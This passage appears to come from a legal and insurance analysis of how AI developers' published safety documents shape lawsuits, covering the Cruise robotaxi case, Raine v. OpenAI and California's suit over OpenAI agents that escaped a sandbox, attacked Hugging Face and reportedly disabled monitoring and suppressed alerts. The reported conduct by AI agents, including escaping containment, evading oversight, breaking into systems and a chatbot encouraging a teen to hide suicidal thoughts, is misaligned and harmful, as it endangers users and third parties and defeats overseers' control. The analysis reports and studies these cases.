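The Supreme Court of California took the opposite view in *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974). Darrell Ault was injured while using one of the company's vehicles and blamed a part made of an unsuitable aluminum alloy. According to Quimbee's case brief, he introduced evidence that the company switched to malleable iron after the accident. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code makes later measures inadmissible to prove "negligence or culpable conduct." In the text on Justia, the majority reasoned that "culpable conduct" implies fault, which strict product liability doesn't require. The section therefore didn't apply, and Ault could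 use the evidence. One justice dissented.

According to the treatise chapter *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*, the court also thought that excluding the evidence would do little to encourage repairs, because a large manufacturer worried about its image and future lawsuits would make them anyway. This reasoning only partly fits AI developers. They will improve their next model whatever the rule, because they want to sell it. But they can easily leave any comparison with the old model out of the new model's card, and *Ault* gives them a reason to do so.

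Minnesota's version of the rule keeps evidence of later measures out of design-defect, failure-to-warn and strict liability cases, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Court Rules*. Texas excludes it too, but the Texas Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407* lets a plaintiff use a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect to prove that the defect existed. An email telling customers about a model's failure might count as such a notice.

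Most federal courts apply the federal rule even to claims under state law, so a developer would usually rather face a California product claim in federal court. But many leading developers are based in California, and a defendant sued in its home state's courts generally can't move a state-law case to federal court.

The *Ault* exception matters only if the court treats the model as a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues reported that courts had most often declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one, but they thought some states might well decide otherwise for AI.

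### When a new card describes an old model

Developers often compare a new model with its predecessor. Suppose Dana was injured in June and the developer released a new model in September. According to the new model's card, the old model gave dangerous advice in 8% of long test conversations, and extra training on medical questions reduced this to 1% in the new model.

Because the extra training and the 1% figure relate to a later improvement, a federal court would probably exclude them if Dana offered them to prove that the old model was defective. A California state court could admit them for a strict product liability claim.

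Whether the jury could see the 8% figure is less certain, because courts disagree about whether the bar on later measures also covers investigations and reports. Many federal courts have held that it doesn't, since finding out what went wrong doesn't by itself make the accident less likely. The opposing view is that an investigation is the first step of a repair, and that companies will investigate less if plaintiffs can use the findings. In a court that follows the majority, Dana could probably show the jury the 8% figure with the rest of the passage blacked out.

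She would also need to know when the developer ran the test. A test in May or August would be evidence of how the old model behaved, but only a test in May would be evidence of what the developer knew in June. If the test was in May, the developer would have to explain why users heard nothing until September.

The federal rule does not protect the developer from claims by people injured after the improvement. If the developer still sells the old model in October and it injures someone else, that person can use the whole passage as evidence. Their case would be strong because the developer knew about the 8%, had a safer model, and kept selling the old one. Before publishing a comparison like this, a developer should decide what to do about customers who still use the old model.

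### The Cruise robotaxi case

A risk statement can also cause legal trouble if it contradicts something else the company said. Shareholders alleged such a contradiction in *Shamoon v. GM*, a securities fraud case about robotaxis.

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told reporters that the car had stopped on impact but did not mention the dragging. Over the next five weeks, as the company and officials released more of the facts, GM's shares fell three times, by about 2.3%, 4.8% and 3%.

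The shareholders claimed that GM, Cruise and six executives had misled them about the technology since 2021, and that some of these defendants had also misled them about the accident. They had to allege, among other things, that a statement was false, that the person who made it knew this or was reckless about it (scienter), and that the share price fell when the truth came out. Judge Shalina Kumar ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in March 2025 (*In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, FindLaw). She didn't decide whether anyone committed fraud, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

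GM and Cruise had often described the cars as having "Level 4" autonomy. The term comes from an engineering society's scale, so Kumar could test the statements against the definition. A Level 4 system must do all the driving in the conditions it is designed for and bring the car to a safe stop when it can't continue. The shareholders alleged that remote operators took over 2–4% of the time, for example by directing cars to reverse or make U-turns. They also alleged that cars often stalled in traffic, blocked emergency vehicles, and stayed there until staff collected them. On those facts the cars plausibly met neither requirement, and Kumar let the claim proceed against Cruise and two of its executives.

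The shareholders also objected to the phrase "fully driverless," which they took to mean that the cars drove without human help. Kumar found that reasonable investors would have understood only that the car had no safety driver inside, because GM and Cruise had consistently explained the phrase that way. Cruise had also published a safety report describing its remote operators. The complaint alleged that Cruise had 1.5 workers per car, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles, but that didn't make "fully driverless" false.

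Cruise's former chief executive Daniel Ammann had gone further, telling investors that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop." Kumar thought investors could take this literally, but she dismissed the claim because the complaint didn't connect Ammann with any data on remote assistance. She also dismissed the claim about statements that the cars were safer than human drivers, because the complaint gave no figures for how safely humans drive. A plaintiff who challenges an AI developer's statement that a model is its "safest model yet" might do better, since system cards often include the earlier model's scores.

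Internal safety records largely determined who had to keep defending the Level 4 claim. The shareholders alleged that Ammann's successor, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Wayne West, received serious risk assessments and monthly figures on remote interventions. Kumar inferred from this that both men were at least reckless. She contrasted this with a case against Tesla in which shareholders had identified no such documents reaching Elon Musk. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board, but the complaint didn't show that she knew the facts ruling out Level 4.

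The defendants didn't dispute that the statements about the accident were misleading, so the parties argued about intent. Cruise had since released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company handled the accident. According to that report, Vogt had insisted on approving every video and media statement, and he and other executives continued to give the incomplete account after learning about the dragging. Kumar also noted that Cruise had told some regulators the truth while withholding the full video from others. Cruise did not tell the public about the dragging until October 24, when California suspended its permit.

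*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) says that the court used the regulatory record as a benchmark and found that the gaps supported both falsity and scienter. This overstates the opinion. Falsity wasn't in dispute, and the regulatory record mainly helped to show what Cruise knew and whom it chose to tell.

One of Cruise's reports to regulators was false. Its written account to the federal road safety agency omitted the dragging, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise gave the agency the full video the same day but never corrected the account, even in a later report ten days after the accident. It admitted the offense and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors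 hold back a criminal charge while a company meets certain conditions.

In February 2026, Kumar dismissed GM and its executives from the shareholders' case because they hadn't made the only statements still at issue against them, which were about Cruise's readiness to make money (Bloomberg Law, *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis*, 2026). The shareholders had conceded at a hearing that each defendant could be held liable only for its own statements, according to GM's law firm (Paul, Weiss, *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action*, 2026).

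The claims against Cruise continue. The shareholders have asked the judge to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other investors (Kim, *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit*, 2026). Cruise opposed the request in September (Chiem, *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit*, 2026).

### Records that contradict each other

AI's closest equivalent to "Level 4" is a term that a developer defines in its own safety framework. If the developer tells investors that a model falls below the framework's second risk tier, investors can check the claim against the framework.

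Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, expect many more such comparisons because new state laws require so many records. Besides public reports, New York requires confidential summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months. Connecticut's SB 5 requires large developers to send their officers and directors quarterly summaries of internal staff reports about catastrophic risk. Barra avoided the Level 4 claim because the complaint didn't show that the relevant facts had reached her, a defense that will be harder to make for an AI executive who receives a summary every quarter.

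A company can contradict its own published statements without intending to deceive anyone. Pao and colleagues give an example in which a company's transparency report describes incident procedures for one family of models, but its chief executive later tells investors that the procedures cover all systems built on the company's models. They advise companies to check public statements for words such as "all," "every" and "fully." Dana's developer would have a similar problem if its advertising promised safe answers "however long you chat." The system card would be evidence that the promise was false and that the company knew it.

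Consumers often find it harder than investors to sue together over a false statement. In October 2026, a federal appeals court decertified a class action by people who said Tesla had misled them about self-driving. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court found no proof that all the class members had seen the same statement on Tesla's website.

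Shareholders can usually argue instead that a public statement affects the share price, and therefore everyone who trades, whether or not they read it. In the Cruise case, Kumar cited an earlier ruling that even technical information in medical journals can count if analysts use it. A system card could count for the same reason once its developer has public shareholders.

Pao and colleagues recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements, because a plaintiff can't easily measure it against a formal definition. The Level 4 ruling supports this advice, but the ruling on "fully driverless" suggests that it is better to define terms. GM and Cruise won on that phrase because they had explained it repeatedly and Cruise had published the facts about its remote operators. An AI developer that defines its terms gets similar protection, and its customers and insurers learn more than they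 would from a vague claim.

### When publication protects the developer

Kierans and colleagues argue that transparency reduces liability for responsible developers. They draw on evidence from other industries, including a study of nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who concluded from research with judges, attorneys and insurers that thorough records of how an operator manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. This gives the argument some support, but nuclear power has a statutory cap on accident liability that AI developers lack. The study also covered governance records as a whole, so it doesn't show what happens when a company publishes a specific failure.

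Publication both helped and hurt Cruise in its case. The safety report on remote operators helped because Cruise published it before the dispute and because courts assume that reasonable investors take account of public information. Courts don't assume that a chatbot user has read a system card, so Dana's developer can't expect the same benefit.

Publishing the findings of the accident investigation both helped and hurt Cruise. Prosecutors counted it as cooperation when they agreed to defer the criminal charge, but the shareholders used the Quinn Emanuel report as evidence of intent. Cruise also disclosed, in discussing its recall, an estimate that a similar collision could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The shareholders used that estimate to help connect the fall in GM's share price with the Level 4 statements.

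Cruise would have done better if it had disclosed the dragging on October 3. GM's shares might have fallen anyway, but shareholders can't recover a loss merely because a company truthfully reported bad news. They would have had no basis for their claim about the accident statements, and an accurate report to the road safety agency would have avoided the criminal charge. The Level 4 claim could still have gone ahead.

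Publishing test results also helps a developer show that it took care, if it acted on them. The card is good evidence for the defense if the developer found the dangerous advice, retrained the model, tested it again and delayed the release, but it is good evidence for Dana if the developer found the problem and released the model unchanged. Even a clear warning may not protect the developer if it could have removed the danger at reasonable cost, because many courts treat unsafe design as a separate ground for liability.

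Saying nothing about a risk protects a company better against lawsuits from shareholders than from injured users, who can sue without a misleading statement. The main securities fraud rule forbids false statements and omissions that make other statements misleading, so shareholders have little basis for a claim under it when a company says nothing about a subject.

### Disclosure of evidence in Europe

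Most European countries have nothing as broad as American discovery, so a European Dana would traditionally have relied more on what the developer chose to publish. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives her another way to get evidence. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The directive expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defects.

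Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

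A sentence like the one in Dana's system card could help a claimant make her case plausible enough to get an order for the developer's test records. A developer that left the sentence out would gain little if the claimant's chat log were enough on its own to get the order. It would also risk the presumption of a defect if it then refused to hand over the records.

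## How plaintiffs have used AI developers' own safety documents

Dana is invented, but real plaintiffs have already made many of the arguments her lawyer would make. They have quoted developers' system cards and blog posts, interviews with executives, and a registration statement as evidence against the developers. Most often they want to prove that the developer knew or should have known of a danger. Some try to show that the developer's conduct contradicted its assurances, and others that a safer design or procedure was feasible. One group of plaintiffs treats the developers' warnings as an admission that nobody can control the risk, and argues that a court should therefore step in.

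### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26. Their *First Amended Complaint*, written by the lawyer Jay Edelson and colleagues, alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with Adam, urged him to hide his thoughts from his family, and offered to draft a note to his parents. It claims, under both strict liability and negligence, that the model Adam used, GPT-4o, had a defective design and that OpenAI failed to warn about it. It also includes claims for unfair competition and wrongful death.

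The Raines rely partly on the system card for GPT-5, a later model. OpenAI published the card on August 7, 2025, almost four months after Adam's death, and included scores for GPT-4o. According to the Raines, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-question tests, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published the same month, lists the same scores alongside those of other models.

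| Share of tests in which the model avoided forbidden content | GPT-4o | o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test, self-harm | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Harder test, self-harm intent | 84.9% | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| Harder test, self-harm instructions | 73.5% | 90.1% | 91.0% |

The Raines' numbers match OpenAI's, but their description needs correcting. They call 73.5% a success rate for "identifying" self-harm instructions. The test measured how often the model avoided complying with requests for forbidden content, so GPT-4o failed in about a quarter of the cases on instructions. The Raines also attribute GPT-4o's lower score on a second test to longer conversations. OpenAI described that test as more challenging and less straightforward, as well as having more turns, so the scores don't show how much of the drop came from length. The other models also did worse on the second test,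 though GPT-4o's score fell furthest.

Like the 8% figure in Dana's case, the 73.5% score is evidence of how the older model behaved, so it supports the claim of defective design regardless of when OpenAI ran the test. It is evidence of OpenAI's knowledge only if the company had the score by April 2025. In August, OpenAI described the harder test as new, so it may not have had the result by then.

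The Raines therefore also attack the older tests. They allege that OpenAI built GPT-4o for long conversations but tested its safety almost entirely with single questions, so its perfect scores meant little. If so, OpenAI should have known about the problem even if it didn't. But the Raines infer this testing method from the GPT-5 card, and they claim only that the card "suggests" it. OpenAI's 2024 test records would show whether they are right, and the card gives their lawyers a good reason to request those records.

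On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post called "Helping people when they need it most." The company wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable as exchanges grew longer. It gave the example of a chatbot that first points a user to a suicide hotline but, many messages later, gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

This is better evidence of knowledge than the test score, because OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the problem "over time," though it didn't say when. The Raines allege that OpenAI either found the flaw before release and released the model anyway, or found it later and kept the model on sale. The second allegation helps them prove failure to warn only if OpenAI found the flaw before Adam died. They also claim that OpenAI admitted the flaw only because their lawsuit had exposed its testing methods. That is hard to establish because the lawsuit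 and the post came out on the same day.

The Raines cite OpenAI's published rules for its models as evidence that a feasible alternative existed. Guidelines from July 2022 listed self-harm among the content ChatGPT should refuse to provide. On May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec. OpenAI now instructed ChatGPT to let people in distress feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation." In February 2025, OpenAI left suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered them in a section about taking extra care. The Raines point out that OpenAI still told the model to refuse requests for copyrighted material, so it was evidently able to write a strict rule.

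The February version also warned that a model could cause harm by following a user's instructions, and gave self-harm instructions as an example. The Raines quote this warning to show that OpenAI knew of the risk. Unlike the GPT-5 card, the warning predates Adam's death, so its timing isn't in doubt.

OpenAI has a reasonable reply on the rule changes. The Raines read the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text they quote covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A teenager who says he feels hopeless isn't asking for that, and a flat refusal isn't obviously the safest response. The reply is weaker for the conversations in which, according to the Raines, Adam asked about methods and got answers. Those answers would have broken even the February rules, which still said the model must not encourage or enable self-harm.

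### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated, and reached the internet. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 and said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports an allegation that about 700 agents took part.

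California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and people online. No court had ruled on either claim when the outlet published its report, just after the filing.

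The state is asking for injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair competition, disgorgement of profits, and a penalty of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business, the penalties would total at most $400,000. A court could count many more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement separately, but an injunction that changes how OpenAI tests models is probably a greater risk to the company than the penalties.

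The title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. The attack on Hugging Face probably fell well short of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and the older laws have no such threshold.

Bonta uses OpenAI's warnings as evidence that the company knew of the risk. According to the complaint, OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could behave deceptively and destructively to finish a task, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable." A general warning about AI and hacking falls well short of showing that OpenAI knew a particular sandbox would fail. The state also alleges, more specifically, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. If the state can prove that, it will have little need for the earlier warnings.

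The state also alleges that OpenAI contradicted its public assurances by breaking its own internal policies and continuing to test despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. In the state's paraphrase, OpenAI assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and with constant oversight, using sandboxes strong enough to contain the models. Phrases such as "constant oversight" have no engineering definition like the one for "Level 4" in the Cruise case, so the internal policies may matter a good deal because they could show what OpenAI itself understood such promises to require.

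The state points to safeguards that OpenAI already had as a feasible alternative. It alleges that the company includes them in released models but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. OpenAI could answer that it can't measure a model's hacking ability if the model refuses to hack. That would explain the missing refusals but not a weak sandbox or poor monitoring. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that after the attack the company made the damaging admission that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

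The state says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the most widely reported number in the case, though it didn't come from a publication. NPR notes that it is higher than both the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly and the number outside researchers had found. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents," which could suggest that the others were similar. IBTimes UK describes them more carefully as cases that OpenAI itself reported, not as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The public learned of the total from the complaint, so OpenAI lost the chance to explain how serious each case was.

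Bonta also cites findings that OpenAI published after the attack. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These findings help the state seek an injunction, because it needs to persuade the court that the danger continues, and recent research by the defendant is good evidence of that. They do not prove what OpenAI knew in July.

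OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

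The state disputes the claim of transparency. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that's accurate, OpenAI published a good deal about some incidents but withheld details about the rest. Its reports may help show that it responded responsibly to the attack on Hugging Face, but they don't meet a demand for information about all the incidents.

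Pusateri's claim that other companies have the same problem has more support. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But the tugboat case showed that an industry's common practice isn't a complete defense to negligence, and it may not be one here. OpenAI's own account of the attack could also hurt it. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence of what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards." A lawyer for the state could read this as a concession that OpenAI's safeguards weren't proper, though OpenAI presumably meant it as a lesson for everyone.

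### Warnings as grounds for an injunction

Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups asked the same court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*. In the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups' lawyers, Matthew Platkin, Jason Harrow and Tyler Whitmer, make one claim under the same law that California used.

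The Raines and California quote OpenAI largely to show that it hid something or failed to keep its promises, while the four groups quote the developers because they agree with them. After describing the companies' predictions of catastrophe, the groups write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly," and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity." They also quote a passage on the limits of insurance from Anthropic's amended registration statement, filed two days before the lawsuit. They argue that the developers know they have no reliable way to control their systems, and that someone must therefore stop them.

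The quotations vary a lot in strength. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, long before the systems in dispute existed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke of "making sure humanity maintains control," which expresses a concern but is hardly an admission that Meta can't do so. The groups say the developers put high odds on extreme devastation, "including the deaths of literally every human being," but Amodei's 25% was for a much vaguer outcome. The groups also say the threat he described includes a large biological attack, but for that they cite a 2023 news report, published two years before he gave the figure.

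Even if a court accepted every quotation as a sincere estimate of the risk, the groups would still have to show that the companies' conduct is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The warnings make fraud harder to prove, since the companies gave them in public, so "unfair" is a better fit. The groups could also argue that the conduct is unlawful, because they allege that AI systems are already breaking the law. They list agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data from Georgia. These incidents are stronger evidence than predictions because a judge can examine what happened and who was responsible.

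The groups' case also conflicts with California's, which makes it awkward for OpenAI to defend against both. California dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and says that better containment and monitoring would have prevented the attack. The groups say that no reliable method of control exists. If OpenAI tells California that the whole industry is struggling with an unsolved problem, the groups can quote that in their own case. If it tells the groups that good safeguards can control its agents, California will ask why it didn't use them. OpenAI could try to avoid this by arguing that its current safeguards keep the risk acceptably low without eliminating it. To prove that, it would need detailed evidence of how well those safeguards work, including the kind of incident records that California accuses it of withholding.

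Not publishing general warnings would help a developer somewhat in a case like this one, because the groups' complaint relies on them heavily. But Anthropic wrote its insurance passage for people who were about to buy its shares, and those investors could have brought claims if it had left out a serious risk.

### The states' chatbot cases

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) consists of the words "Not so" and a footnote to OpenAI's web page about parental controls in ChatGPT. When announcing the case, the Attorney General accused OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children.

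At least eight states had similar cases against OpenAI by the time California sued over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Associated Press. The states allege that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia, and coaching people to harm themselves or others. In October, OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

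Unlike a system card, the parental controls page tells parents about protections, not failures. A contradiction claim normally starts with a reassurance like this. Test results and incident reports can then help prove the reassurance false, as California is trying to do with OpenAI's statements about its sandboxes. A developer worried about such claims would gain more from making its reassurances accurate than from publishing less about its failures. For instance, it could tell parents on that page that safeguards weaken in long conversations.

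### Whether silence would have prevented the lawsuits

Lawyers write complaints before discovery, when public documents are among the few sources they have, so they would quote those documents even if their clients had decided to sue for other reasons. The quotations therefore don't show that publishing risk information gets developers sued. It is more informative to remove the published material from each case and see what remains.

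| Lawsuit | Evidence from other sources | What the developers' publications and public statements added |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine* | Adam's conversations, former employees, press reports | GPT-4o's test scores, the blog post on long conversations, the dated rule changes |
| *California v. OpenAI* | Hugging Face, outside researchers, OpenAI's answers to the state | Old warnings and assurances, some further incidents, later research on monitoring |
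| *Irreplaceable Education Fund* | Press reports of incidents, independent experts | Most of the statements about catastrophe, including the insurance passage |

The Raines would almost certainly have sued without any of OpenAI's publications. Their son's conversations are the core of the case, and they read them without help from OpenAI's researchers. They also had public criticism from former employees. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," and the engineer William Saunders described safety work rushed to meet release dates. Without the publications, the Raines' allegations about what OpenAI knew would have had less support until discovery, and a judge might have been more willing to dismiss some of them.

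OpenAI couldn't have kept the July attack secret by saying nothing, because, according to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. At most, silence might have delayed the public from learning whose agents were responsible. California also had powers that private plaintiffs lack. It opened a formal investigation in August, and the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that wanted more information about the same attack.

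Publication probably mattered more for the lesser-known incidents. NPR reports that OpenAI had begun disclosing some of these voluntarily and that the lawsuit mentions them. The state uses them to argue that the Hugging Face attack was part of a pattern, which makes an injunction easier to justify. Some of the affected organizations might never have noticed that an OpenAI agent had entered their systems. This is the best evidence in these cases that voluntary disclosure can hurt a developer in court, although the state would have asked about other incidents anyway.

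Officials have also acted against OpenAI without relying on its risk publications. The Florida Attorney General opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. British Columbia sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Such a case depends on what the company saw in its own records and whether it told anyone.

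These cases suggest that publishing the stray-password result would affect *D*, the damages when a plaintiff has the evidence, more than *p*, the chance of harm and a lawsuit. The main exception is the four groups' case, which seeks no damages and might not exist if the developers had never talked about catastrophe.

It is harder to tell whether developers that publish less also face fewer lawsuits. California sued OpenAI but not Anthropic or Meta, although all three had disclosed break-ins by their models, so disclosing a break-in wasn't enough to bring a lawsuit from the state. The four groups sued all five companies, including Meta, although the opening pages of their complaint quote little against Meta beyond mild remarks by Zuckerberg. One of California's grievances against OpenAI was that it had withheld information. But OpenAI also had a particularly serious incident and a very popular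 chatbot, either of which would attract lawsuits however much it published.

A fair comparison would count lawsuits per user or per incident, and would separate companies that publish little because little has gone wrong from those that are hiding something. In any such count, a company that kept a similar break-in secret would look like one that had never had a break-in.

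## What insurers need to price frontier AI, and what public documents give them

An insurer that covers a frontier developer may have to pay for lawsuits like these, so its underwriter needs to estimate how many to expect and what they will cost. System cards and incident reports help with part of that estimate but leave out most of the numbers an underwriter would use. For the largest risks, a developer might not get coverage even with good numbers.

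### How a disclosure changes a premium

A premium consists of the expected loss, the insurer's expenses and the risk load. Suppose a developer's model might cause one loss of $100 million next year. The underwriter has little information, so she puts the chance between 0% and 4% and uses the midpoint, 2%, as her best estimate. Her expected loss is $2 million, and she adds $500,000 for expenses. The figures in this example and the worked examples below are invented.

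The risk load has two parts. She adds $1 million because the insurer must hold enough capital to pay a $100 million claim, and its investors want a return on that capital. She adds another $1 million in case her estimate is too low. At 4%, the top of her range, the expected loss would be $4 million, $2 million above her best estimate, and her rule is to add half of that difference. The premium comes to $4.5 million.

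The developer then publishes test results that narrow her range to a single percentage point.

| | Before publication | Good news | Mildly bad news | Very bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of the loss | 0% to 4% | 0.5% to 1.5% | 2% to 3% | 3% to 4% |
| Expected loss | $2.00 million | $1.00 million | $2.50 million | $3.50 million |
| Charge for uncertainty | $1.00 million | $0.25 million | $0.25 million | $0.25 million |
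| Charge for capital | $1.00 million | $1.00 million | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| Expenses | $0.50 million | $0.50 million | $0.50 million | $0.50 million |
| Premium | $4.50 million | $2.75 million | $4.25 million | $5.25 million |

Good news cuts the premium by more than it cuts the expected loss, because it also makes the underwriter more certain of her estimate. For the same reason, mildly bad news lowers the premium even though it raises the expected loss. The premium rises only if the underwriter's best estimate goes above 2.75%.

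A disclosure can also make an underwriter less certain. If the developer reports a kind of failure she had never considered, without saying how often it happens, she might extend her range to 8%. Her best estimate would rise to 4% and the premium to $7.5 million. Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins could have this effect.

### What an underwriter needs to know

Dana's developer reported that its old model gave dangerous advice in 8% of long test conversations. An underwriter would need several more figures to turn that into an expected loss. Suppose users have 10 million such conversations a year and the model fails in 8% of them, or 800,000 times. If one failure in 100,000 causes a serious injury, half of the injured people sue, and each lawsuit costs $5 million, the developer can expect four lawsuits and a loss of $20 million. If one failure in 10,000 causes a serious injury, the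 expected loss is $200 million.

The system card gives only the 8%, and that figure may be wrong for ordinary use because testers often choose difficult conversations. OpenAI's 2025 model card for gpt-oss has the same limitation. Its scores don't measure how often real users ask for self-harm instructions or what happens to those users afterward.

The table below compares an underwriter's main needs with what that card contains and what California requires large developers to publish.

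| What the underwriter needs | Do these documents supply it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of losses in real use | Partly, through failure rates in tests | Failures per million real conversations or tasks |
| Severity | Very little | The cost of each incident |
| Exposure | No | How much each customer uses the model, and for what |
| Correlation | No | Which policyholders depend on the same model |
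| Effect of safeguards | Partly, through test scores for different models | How well safeguards work in a customer's own system |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how insurers could fill these gaps. The lead author and three others work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI agents and helps insure them. Other authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI, the insurer QBE and the broker Aon. Several of these employers would gain from the larger insurance market that the report recommends, although the report states that not every author endorses every claim.

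The report proposes this formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Multiplying the first three terms gives the expected loss. If an average incident costs $200,000, one task in a million causes an incident, and the customer's agents perform 5 million tasks a year, the expected loss is $1 million. The underwriter might multiply this by 0.8 for good safeguards, by 1.5 because the customer is a bank, and by 1.25 because one fault could hit many policyholders at once. That gives $1.5 million, and a 10% profit margin brings the premium to about $1.67 million. The formula has no separate term for the insurer's expenses.

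Insurers normally estimate probability from past claims, but AI changes too fast for old claims to be a reliable guide. Trout and colleagues suggest using tests instead. An evaluation under conditions like the customer's can show how often a system fails. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, can show how bad a failure could be. To measure exposure, they want developers to tell insurers how heavily each policyholder uses a model, much as some motor insurers collect driving data.

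Most of the questions on the list are about the customer. An underwriter should ask whether an agent only recommends actions or carries them out, who supervises it, how often people override it, and whether the customer keeps records of near misses. A system card can't provide this information, because two banks that use the same model have the same card, even if one secures its passwords and the other lets the agent operate without restrictions.

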